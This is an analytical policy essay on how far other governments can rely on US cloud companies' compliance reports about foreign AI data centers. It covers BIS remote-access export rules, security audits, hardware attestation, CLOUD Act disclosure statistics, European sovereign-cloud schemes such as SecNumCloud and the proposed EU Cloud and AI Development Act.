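# How far other governments can trust US cloud companies' compliance reports

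## What US cloud companies report about their foreign data centers, and to whom

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle are hyperscalers, companies that rent out computing power from very large data centers in many countries. Many of the data centers they now build abroad hold AI chips, which customers use to train models or to answer users' requests (inference). Each such job is called a workload. The US government controls the export of these chips, so the companies that ship and operate them must tell it where the chips went, who owns the buyer and, in some cases, who rents time on them. A compliance report, or compliance attestation, is a company's formal statement that its data centers, customers or workloads meet stated rules.

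Other governments may eventually need such statements too. An agreement to limit AI, such as a ban on unannounced training runs above a certain size, would have to hold in rented data centers as well as in those the AI laboratories own, and the company that operates a data center is the obvious first source on what happened inside it. But US cloud companies report mostly to the US government. China is a rival of the United States, and many neutral states that host US cloud companies or buy from them have their own reasons for caution about relying on those reports.

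Suppose a US company runs an AI data center in Johor, Malaysia, while an agreement that prohibits certain AI training is in force. Brazil has also signed the agreement. The company states in writing that no prohibited training took place at the data center. Brazilian officials can conclude only that the company was willing to make that statement, which is some evidence that it is true if a false statement would carry a penalty somewhere. Whether they can conclude more depends on what kind of statement it is and exactly what the company is claiming, and people are confused about both.

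### Three uses of the word "attestation"

In the simplest sense, an attestation is a company's own statement, signed by an officer. Its credibility rests on the company's liability and reputation, and no one outside the company has to verify it.

An audit opinion is an outside auditor's signed conclusion about a company's statement, judged against a named standard. American accountants call the work behind it an attestation engagement. The auditor tests a sample of the company's procedures and concludes whether the statement is accurate. The opinion is limited to the scope of the statement and the standard. If management states that it reviews its access logs every month, the auditor tests whether it does, but doesn't examine which customers the log entries relate to.

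In hardware attestation, a chip signs a message that identifies the software it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. At start-up, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If the check passes, a genuine chip of that make has recently loaded exactly that software. The check doesn't show who paid for the job or what the chips in the next rack were doing, and if the software is a general-purpose training program, it reveals little about the model.

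The Johor sentence is a company statement. The company very likely has clean audit opinions on its security, and its newest chips can very likely sign messages about their software, but neither fact means that anyone audited the statement or measured what it describes.

### Four claims inside one sentence

"No prohibited training took place there" also packs together several claims that need different evidence.

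One is about who the customers were. A firm with a Singapore address may belong to a parent company in Shenzhen, so the provider has to verify each customer's identity and trace who owns it. This is called a know-your-customer check, and it is paperwork that companies know how to do.

Ownership records don't show what a customer ran. The same well-documented customer can adjust a small model one week and train a very large one the next without any change in those records. Providers also have a limited view of their customers' jobs, and the limits depend on which service the customer buys.

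A report can also be incomplete even if every line in it is true, because it may leave out a data hall, a customer or a month. A training run split between two sites can appear as two smaller runs, each under the limit. Checking the listed items more carefully does not reveal what is missing, so a verifier needs to compare the report with an independent measure, such as a count of chips or the amount of electricity used.

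Last, the sentence implies that no government ordered the company to omit a customer, alter a record, or secretly run something itself. A company could be truthful about everything else and legally unable to be candid about this, since US law (the CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known example) reaches data that American providers control wherever they store it. An official in Washington can mostly ignore this claim because the government involved would be their own, but it may well be Beijing's main concern.

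### The export rule of November 2026

The main reporting channel comes from a new rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the public is still commenting on it.

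Until then, renting was largely free. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed the position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) calls this a loophole that Chinese firms used. BIS gave its aim in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026): existing restrictions should not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements". ("Super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI, after an executive order.)

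The rule mainly requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a license. A data center that already had such customers has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one or face future export restrictions.

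"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's note on an earlier rule, equates 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips. That makes 15,800 per chip, about the figure for Nvidia's H100, so the threshold works out as

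$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s.}$$

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), instead divides by 4,800, one of the TPP thresholds for BIS's strictest chip category, and gets 2,500 chips. Both numbers are small for a hyperscaler. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform a little over 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just short of the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

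The threshold, though, measures the capacity offered to one class of customer. A limit on training would count the operations used to train a model, which a company can comply fully with BIS's rule without ever counting. The company also has some control over which capacity is counted together. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources and balance workloads as one unit. It suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

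This part of the rule mainly requires companies to find out who their customers are. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. Two provisions also concern what customers run. According to 日本時事新聞, a customer from outside China counts as Chinese under the rule if the exporter knows that it is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying a model to one. BIS also exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as a shopping site's product rankings, provided it receives a report. Anything that generates new text, images or software falls outside the exemption, even if it also makes recommendations. So someone will be telling BIS that a given customer ran only recommender systems, and that claim looks hard to verify.

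The Johor data center falls under a separate part of the rule. BIS now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips in those countries will end up elsewhere. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, discusses the rule alongside the case of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. US-headquartered companies are exempt from the new license requirement if reports are filed. This exemption is the ordinary route for a hyperscaler in Malaysia.

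The exporter, reexporter or transferor files the report, according to Morrison Foerster. If a server maker ships to the Johor site, the server maker reports, and the cloud company may file nothing. 日本時事新聞 lists the report's contents as the names, addresses and telephone numbers of all parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination, and the product's name, classification and total processing performance (TPP). The list is not exhaustive, but its items all describe individual shipments, and none covers how the chips were used afterwards, month by month or year by year.

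BIS's estimate of the paperwork also suggests that the reports contain little detail. It expects about 970 more reports a year, taking 440 hours and costing $16,720, or about 27 minutes and $17 per report. These are net figures, so the average is rough, but 27 minutes is too short to document a year of workloads. An official who read all the reports would know how many chips went to American-owned sites in Malaysia and whose names were on the forms, but not what any of the chips had computed.

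License applications presumably contain more information, since BIS reviews them case by case and will want to know the end use. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, keeps what companies submit in license applications and required reports confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Malaysia has no right to a copy. In the rule, BIS treats Malaysia as a place to watch. It says it will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower export-control status.

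An earlier scheme would have come closer to a compliance report on AI itself. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up conditions for trusted data center operators under what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. An American company with this status could place no more than half of its total AI computing power outside the United States, measured on fixed reporting dates, and the conditions included a section on advanced AI training. The company would have reported regularly on all of its AI computing power, so the reports would have at least partly addressed completeness. BIS never enforced the scheme, and the November rule formally removes it.

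### Microsoft, G42 and the chips in the UAE

According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), another law firm's guide, the current administration has applied many of the abandoned scheme's controls and know-your-customer requirements country by country or case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) similarly includes know-your-customer checks against unauthorized remote access as one of its conditions for chips bound for China.

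The best-known deal is Microsoft's in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with a history of using Chinese suppliers, along with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The companies say it commits them to US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. Microsoft therefore polices G42's compliance while owning part of G42 and selling through it.

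Smith wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under export licenses from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had approved licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more that September. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. If Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, the chips total about 410 million TPP, roughly 34 times the amount that BIS now treats as significant for a Chinese customer.

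Smith also wrote that the chips were for giving customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft itself and providers of open-source models. Hyperscalers rarely say publicly what workloads run in their foreign data centers, but this statement is one sentence in a blog post, with no figures for any customer and nothing to check it against. The public knows who the parties to the agreement are, what subjects it covers and roughly how many chips the licenses allow. The text of the agreement, the license conditions and any reports Microsoft files under them remain private.

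The UAE still comes closest to being an exception among neutral states, because the companies say they give their assurances to both the US and UAE governments. Abu Dhabi secured this by being host, customer and investor at once, and by satisfying Washington about its ties to China. Few neutral states could do the same. Third governments know the arrangement exists but get nothing else from it.

### What reaches everyone else

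As customers, foreign governments routinely receive one kind of document from the largest US cloud companies, the results of independent security audits. Any large buyer of cloud services can ask for the provider's SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate.

SOC 2 is an audit opinion based on criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The audit must cover security, and the company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management describes the system and states that its controls meet the criteria. An accounting firm then gives its opinion, either on the design of the controls at one date (Type 1) or on how they worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months (Type 2). Providers release the full report under a confidentiality agreement. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company defines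 the scope of the system it wants certified and lists which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies. An accredited body then inspects the system and follows up yearly over a three-year cycle.

These audits are serious and, unlike any BIS filing, give outsiders a signed conclusion from a firm other than the cloud company. They are useful to a government choosing where to put its tax records. But neither standard has a criterion about what customers compute. Under what providers call "shared responsibility", the provider secures the building, the hardware and the layer that separates one customer from another, while each customer is responsible for what it runs on top. If a customer trained a forbidden model on well-guarded, promptly patched servers, that would not affect the provider's SOC 2 opinion.

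The standards also do not establish that a company has disclosed all its data centers, as an AI agreement would need. A competent SOC 2 auditor checks that the list it samples from is complete, but only within the system that management described, so the audit does not cover a data center left out of that description. The standards barely address government interference. ISO 27001 calls for a company to identify and meet its legal obligations, so an American provider that obeys a valid and secret US order conforms to the standard.

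A few governments have set up limited reporting requirements of their own. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and thirty days' notice before anyone moves American AI chips out of or through the country, which gives its trade ministry a record of chip movements much like the one BIS keeps. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold for training compute. Unlike Malaysia's record, this notice covers training, but it comes from the developer, and the cloud company whose chips were used does not sign it.

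The Brazilian officials could therefore get a security audit of the Johor data center, if Brazil buys from the same provider, and perhaps whatever Malaysia chose to share about chips crossing its border. The shipment reports and license files would be in Washington, and even those would not show whether the training took place. China has less information, since it receives nothing through any of these channels, and under BIS's rule Chinese companies are the customers whom everyone else must identify. If a Chinese company rented chips in Johor, Beijing could ask it what it had run there, but would have only the American company's word about the other tenants.

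## The case for trusting the reports, as the companies and Washington make it

American cloud companies argue that foreign governments can trust their reports because lying would do the companies too much harm. Outside auditors inspect them, contracts bind them, and foreign customers could leave if they caught a company lying. The US government adds that independent judges limit what its officials can demand from the companies. Nearly all of this argument concerns customer data, because foreign governments have so far worried mostly about Washington reading their files. An AI agreement would instead require the companies to report accurately what their customers ran on their servers.

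### Contracts, lawsuits and locked hardware

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes its main promise in its standard contract. In the May 2026 text, which appears in ConductAtlas' *AWS Customer Agreement* (2026), AWS undertakes not to disclose a customer's content to any government unless the law or "a binding order of a governmental body" requires it. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* says the company checks that a demand is valid, tries to send the authorities to the customer instead, notifies the customer if the law allows, and challenges overbroad or unlawful demands. If AWS still has to comply, it says it hands over as little as it can.

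The promise has a wide exception for binding orders, but it still bars AWS from giving officials data voluntarily. A customer could sue if AWS gave an American official data merely because the official asked, but would have no such claim if AWS \
gave it up under a valid warrant.

Microsoft can point to its challenge to a US warrant for a customer's emails, which it stored in Dublin. It refused to comply in 2013 and won in a federal appeals court in 2016. The case was before the Supreme Court in 2018 when Congress, with Microsoft's support, passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the question in the government's favor. Microsoft and other companies also went to court for the right to publish approximate numbers of national security orders, and the government agreed to allow this in January 2014. These cases show that a large American company will sometimes fight its own government in court over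 foreign data, though the Dublin case also shows that Congress can change the law after the company wins.

The companies also argue that they can't hand over customer data they have no way to read. AWS says its staff can't access customers' workloads on its Nitro System, the hardware and software that its rented servers run on. NCC Group, an independent cybersecurity firm, has validated the design, and AWS has written the restriction into its service terms. Microsoft makes a similar claim about Azure Confidential Compute, which runs workloads inside protected hardware. *The CLOUD Act*, a short Microsoft explainer, says the company is "incapable of accessing data without customer assistance and consent".

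If AWS staff can't see into a customer's workload, a ministry that wants to keep tax records from Washington has better protection than a promise. But AWS is then badly placed to certify, for an AI agreement, that a workload wasn't a prohibited training run. It would have to judge from external evidence, such as how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

Auditors examine much of the rest. AWS's *Summer 2026 SOC 1 report is now available* (2026) announces an audit report on 185 services for the year to June 30, 2026. SOC 1 covers controls that matter to customers' financial accounts, so it addresses AI workloads no more directly than the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits do. But the audit makes it harder for a company to invent its claims wholesale, because an outside firm tests the company's procedures and signs the report.

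### How often the companies say they hand over foreign data

Law enforcement agencies around the world made 190 requests for enterprise customers' data in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. In 96 cases Microsoft rejected the request, redirected it or had no data to give, or the agency withdrew it. Microsoft disclosed content, such as emails or files, in 45 cases, 31 of them to US law enforcement, and only non-content data, such as connection logs, in the other 49.

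Foreign governments will care most about a smaller number. Microsoft gave US law enforcement content relating to three non-US enterprise customers whose data was outside the United States. One was in the EU or the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Microsoft has published comparable figures in one-page summaries since at least the start of 2024:

| Half-year | Enterprise requests worldwide | Non-US customers whose content, held abroad, went to US law enforcement | Of these, in the EU or EFTA | Disclosures of Azure customers' content |
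|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Azure is the Microsoft service through which customers rent AI chips, so the last column comes closest to covering the data centers in an AI agreement. Even the two disclosures in that column may overstate the problem. In the 2025 case, Microsoft says the data belonged to a hacker, not the customer, and that the customer agreed to the disclosure. The EU customer in that half-year was a US government contractor.

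Microsoft says that disclosures of foreign enterprise content to US law enforcement have made up 0.008 percent of the demands it has received since Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The recent rate looks slightly higher, at about 0.013 percent, based on 14 customers in two years and about 55,000 demands in an average year. The bigger problem with these percentages is that almost all the demands are about consumer services such as Outlook.com and Xbox. If the three foreign customers in late 2025 each account for one disclosure, they make up about a tenth of Microsoft's 31 disclosures of enterprise content to US law enforcement. Still, 14 customers in two years is a small number for a company of Microsoft's size, and the companies are right to say that such disclosures are rare in ordinary criminal cases.

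AWS says it has disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting the statistic in 2020. One passage on its page dates the claim "as of June 2025". The figure excludes account details and connection logs, which don't count as content, and anything a foreign customer stores inside the United States.

Google's *Transparency Report* gives the number of requests that involve an "Enterprise Cloud customer" and the percentage that led Google to disclose some information. Neither measure isolates foreign customers whose foreign data went to American authorities, so Google's figures can't be compared with AWS's zero or Microsoft's three. Google and Microsoft also define enterprise customers differently. Google counts cloud accounts billed by offline invoice and organizations with more than 50 seats of its office software.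 Microsoft's online report counts organizations with more than 50 seats or any Azure subscription, but its one-page summary mentions only the seats. A start-up with ten employees that rents AI chips through Azure would therefore meet the online report's definition but not the summary's. Oracle (2026) also publishes a half-yearly report on law enforcement requests.

None of these enterprise counts appears to include national security orders. Microsoft reports orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) separately, six months late and only in ranges, because US law forbids anything more exact. For the first half of 2025, it reports between 0 and 499 FISA orders for content, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. One person may hold several accounts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many belong to enterprises. Google also excludes national security requests from its enterprise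 counts. AWS doesn't say whether its zero includes them, but it probably doesn't, since companies may publish such numbers only in ranges. A foreign ministry worried about American intelligence agencies therefore learns very little from the enterprise counts, even though they look the most reassuring.

The companies also compile the counts themselves. Google corrected several years of its FISA account figures in January 2021, which shows that it is willing to fix mistakes but also that its published numbers had been wrong for years. Outsiders can catch some errors. Microsoft notifies enterprise customers of demands unless the law forbids it, so a customer who knew of a disclosure could contradict a false count of zero. But 32 percent of the US legal demands that Microsoft received in the second half of 2025 came with nondisclosure orders, which forbid a company to tell anyone about a demand.

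If every count is correct, Microsoft rarely gives foreign customers' files to the American police. That would give Brazil a little more reason to think that Microsoft resists government pressure, but no more reason to think that Microsoft knows, or would accurately report, what a tenant in Johor computed.

### What Amazon and Microsoft have built for Europe

Both companies have reorganized part of their business to make these promises easier to believe. They now offer sovereign clouds, which are designed to give foreign governments less legal or operational control over the service.

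AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud to customers in January 2026. AWS describes it as entirely within the EU and physically and logically separate from all its other regions. The first site is in the German state of Brandenburg. Auditors have since issued SOC 2 and C5 reports on the service (C5 is the German government's standard for cloud security), and it has seven ISO certifications. Amazon set up German companies, which it still owns, to run the service. It also restricted the service's operation to staff who live in the EU and created an advisory board of EU citizens with at least one member from outside Amazon. According to PYMNTS, Michael Hanisch, the chief technology officer of AWS Germany, told Reuters that the service would keep running even if the EU lost its connection to the global internet or Washington restricted software exports.

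Microsoft has made promises about the data centers it already had, which an Irish subsidiary and the companies under it own or lease. In April 2025 Brad Smith, its president, said that a board of only European nationals would oversee them under European law. He also promised that Microsoft would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and that it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments. Microsoft would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. In June 2025 it added that staff living in Europe would approve and monitor remote access by engineers elsewhere, and would record that access in a log that shows any tampering.

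These arrangements mainly address fears that Washington will read European data or cut off European customers. They don't remove either fear entirely. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate that same month that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. But the arrangements could make a compliance report more trustworthy. If the people who run a data center live in Europe and work for a European company, one of them could sign a statement about its workloads, and a European court could punish that person for lying. Johor has no equivalent, because both companies designed these commitments for Europe.

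### Washington's defense of its own law

The State Department has made its case in cables to American diplomats, which Reuters obtained and other outlets reported. CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) describes a February 2026 cable in which the department accused China of using infrastructure projects to gain "access to international data for surveillance and strategic leverage".

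On June 12 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, and the administration lifted the ban later that month. In his July 16 cable, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told diplomats to answer talk of an American "kill switch", according to the Reuters account in the Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the cable's central line: "There is no government 'magic button.'" The cable also argued that American firms can build AI infrastructure with supply chains "that minimize backdoor risk".

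The denial may well be right about the technology, but the government didn't need a button in June. It issued an order, and a private company stopped serving the whole world.

Rubio's cable of November 23 is about the CLOUD Act itself. It has not been published, but EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) quotes this sentence from it: "The U.S. CLOUD Act should not be conflated with China's data access rules." According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend it* (2026), the talking points are that the Justice Department and the courts oversee American demands, that many other countries have similar laws, and that China compels companies to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal. Rubio objected to France's SecNumCloud certification and the EU's proposed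 Cloud and AI Development Act, and noted that the debate had reached Malaysia. Diplomats have until December 19 to raise the matter with foreign governments, though *反擊數位主權限制 美國務卿下令外交官捍衛雲端法案* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes that date as the deadline for reporting back on the talks.

The safeguards that Rubio cites are real. As AWS sets them out, American investigators need a warrant to get content from a provider, and a judge must first find probable cause that a crime occurred and that evidence of it is in the particular account. Justice Department guidance from 2017 tells prosecutors to seek data from the enterprise itself except in special circumstances. Since May 2023, prosecutors who know the evidence is abroad have also needed approval from the department's Office of International Affairs before they seek an order against a provider in the United States.

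AWS also fairly points out that other countries have comparable powers, citing a 2024 Justice Department filing that lists Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain among them. A government that leaves an American provider for a French one may just be changing which foreign court can reach its data. If the French company does business in the United States, the CLOUD Act may apply to it too.

Both companies cite another safeguard, a provider's ability to challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, but it is narrower than they make it sound. The CLOUD Act's procedure for such challenges covers only conflicts with the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, which must have a data access agreement with the United States. According to Microsoft, only the United Kingdom and Australia have one so far. If an order conflicted with the law of Malaysia, Brazil or China, a provider would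 have to rely on comity, an older and less certain doctrine under which American courts may defer to foreign law.

Washington's defense also deals entirely with demands for evidence of crimes. A judge who reviews a warrant asks whether the police have good reason to open an account, and no judge in that process checks whether a company's statement about its AI workloads is true or complete. Rubio's stated worry was that foreign rules would "block US companies from significant and growing market opportunities". The reported parts of the cable offer foreign governments no way to check what the companies tell them.

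### The penalty for lying to BIS

Much of what the companies report about their AI chips goes to BIS, the export control office, and lying to it is a crime. This part of the case carries over best to AI, though neither the companies nor the State Department stresses it.

US export regulations forbid anyone to make a false or misleading statement to BIS, or to conceal a material fact from it, in connection with an export control document or report. The ban also covers statements made through someone else, which matters in Johor because the server maker may file the report using information from the cloud company. A statement remains in effect, so the company must tell BIS in writing if a material fact changes.

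Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a shipment of 760 H100s at about $30,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be around $46 million, which Microsoft or Amazon could easily pay. The employee who prepares the filing probably worries more about prison, and about BIS barring the company from exporting, though BIS seems unlikely to keep a hyperscaler barred for long.

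Third governments benefit somewhat from this without doing anything. If a Chinese company secretly controlled a tenant in Johor, Washington would badly want to know, and the American operator would be taking a serious risk by hiding it. A government such as Brazil's could therefore reasonably assume that the ownership information in BIS's files is about as good as the operator can make it.

That reasoning holds only when Washington wants accurate reports. If an American laboratory ran a prohibited training job in Johor with the US government's approval, the officials who decide whether to prosecute would already know. The penalty also applies only to what the company tells BIS, mostly about shipments and owners, and Brazil can't see those filings.

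Washington could extend the protection with fairly little effort by requiring the company to file with BIS its statement about training in Johor and send Brazil an identical copy. Lying in that statement would then be a federal crime, although American officials would still decide whether to investigate.

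## Why European and non-aligned governments discount the reports

European critics of the American cloud companies start from that last weakness, that American officials decide what happens to a company that lies. They think the main issue is which government can give the company orders, and that the location of the servers and the honesty of the local staff matter little.

Microsoft's headquarters in Washington State controls its French subsidiary. It chooses the people who run the subsidiary, and its engineers write and update the software. American courts have jurisdiction over the headquarters, so they can order it to do things that only the subsidiary can carry out. Moving the servers to Paris doesn't change this, and neither does hiring scrupulous people there, since they may never hear of the order.

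The critics mostly have the privacy of government files in mind, but the argument carries over to AI. Suppose the US government had a prohibited model trained in Johor and ordered the cloud company to keep it secret. The company would probably report that nothing prohibited had happened, just as it would if that were true. A clean report should change a reader's odds on such a secret run by the ratio

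$$\frac{P(\text{clean report} \mid \text{secret run on US orders})}{P(\text{clean report} \mid \text{no prohibited run})}$$

If the ratio is close to 1, the report is no evidence either way. The ratio should be well below 1 for a run that Washington didn't know about and would want to stop, because the company would risk prosecution by hiding it. So even at its strongest, the argument makes the reports worthless only as evidence against a run that Washington wouldn't want to stop, which is the possibility that worries a rival or a wary ally most.

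The critics assume that a company under a secrecy order would "probably" sign the report, which is the weakest part of their argument. The company might refuse to sign anything, and the missing report would alert Brazil. But the critics don't have to show that a company has ever signed under such an order, only that a foreign government couldn't tell if one had.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

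On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. He testified under oath, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. The senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He answered, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee it"), according to the French Senate's summary of the inquiry's findings, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. Carniaux added that no such transfer had ever happened.

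The refusal made headlines, but a company lawyer under oath could hardly have answered differently. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft's witnesses also admitted they could not oppose an American injunction for data held in France. Both the refusal and the admission follow from the CLOUD Act.

Carniaux's claim that it had never happened is more useful to a government weighing the risk, but much harder to check. Microsoft's count of disclosures to US law enforcement for that half-year includes one European customer but doesn't name the country. If headquarters had received an intelligence order with a secrecy requirement, an executive in Paris might well not have known about it, so Carniaux could have been wrong even if he was completely sincere.

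The testimony led the senators to fear that a foreign government could misuse the data it obtained, or restrict access to services on which Europe depends. These risks need different remedies. If a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the keys, Microsoft has nothing readable to hand over, but encryption doesn't protect the ministry if Microsoft stops the service.

### SecNumCloud, S3NS and Bleu

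France has written both fears into its purchasing rules. Since 2021, ministries that put sensitive data in a commercial cloud have had to choose one with the SecNumCloud qualification, which is granted by ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. In May 2024, Parliament made this a legal duty for particularly sensitive data whose exposure would be likely to harm public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or intellectual property.

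Most of SecNumCloud is ordinary security practice. The unusual part arrived with version 3.2, in 2022, which added protection against laws from outside the EU:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
- No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
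- A supplier from outside the EU must have no practical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to keep operating the service by itself.

The qualification lasts three years, with an annual surveillance audit. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud fails the ownership test because Amazon owns all of it, regardless of how many EU residents operate it.

American technology can still qualify if a European company runs it. S3NS runs Google's cloud software in French data centers and won the qualification in December 2025. The French defense and electronics group Thales controls S3NS, and Google holds a minority stake. Bleu, which belongs to the telecom operator Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's software and was still seeking the qualification when the Senate inquiry reported in the summer of 2025. In both cases the French company employs the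 operators and controls access.

This model protects fairly well against demands for data. An American court can order Google to hand over data it controls, but if the arrangement works as designed, Google doesn't control the files at S3NS. The model offers less protection against a loss of American support. If Washington stopped Google from supplying updates, S3NS could keep its servers running, but any security flaws found afterwards would stay unpatched. The senators thought this exposure serious enough to say that Bleu "ne saurait [...] constituer une solution viable" (could not be a viable solution), because it would prolong French dependence and leave American suppliers able to cut off access.

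For an AI agreement, S3NS or Bleu might provide somewhat more trustworthy compliance reports than Google or Microsoft. A Thales employee could sign the statement about what customers ran, and American officials would have much less power over that person. But the employee would be relying on logs from Google's software, which someone would also have to check, and the French state could pressure Thales. Brazil would be relying on France instead of the United States. It may prefer that, though the French Senate inquiry noted that the United States is not the only country with laws of this kind, naming China and India.

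### The EU's four levels

The European Commission proposed something similar for the whole EU on June 3, 2026, in the Cloud and AI Development Act. The bill would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", which would decide what public bodies may use them for, as Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarizes each level in a few words, and those words already suggest how far an American-controlled provider could get:

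| Level | Main requirement | Could a US-controlled provider meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | Doubtful; depends on the proof that officials accept |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and personnel | No |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no interference from non-EU countries | No |

The American companies have the most to gain at level 2. Amazon could point to its German subsidiaries and resident staff, and Microsoft to its European board and its promise to fight in court, but a skeptical official could respond by quoting Carniaux. S3NS and Bleu should do well on ownership at level 3, but level 4 looks hard for any company that depends on Google or Microsoft for its software.

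The bill is still a proposal. The European Parliament was working from a draft report in November, and EU telecommunications ministers met in Brussels on December 1. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. One unresolved dispute is whether to extend the mandatory requirements from public bodies to private operators of critical services.

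Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, that the bill would probably preserve the status quo. In their view, the Commission describes dependence on foreign providers as a problem of sovereignty but treats it with the tools of information security.

### What neutral states want

Switzerland comes closest to sharing France's concern with confidentiality. In November 2025 privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection commissioners, concluded that public bodies in most cases may not put especially sensitive personal data, or data under a legal duty of secrecy, into software services from large international providers. It allowed an exception if the public body encrypts the data itself and the provider has no access to the key. The exception doesn't depend on who owns the provider, so Microsoft could hold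 a Swiss hospital's files as long as it couldn't read them.

In 2021 the Swiss federal government also chose both US and Chinese companies as its public cloud suppliers: Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Alibaba. A government that buys from both sides presumably doesn't take either side's assurances as final. It can also switch between suppliers, which gives it a little leverage over each of them.

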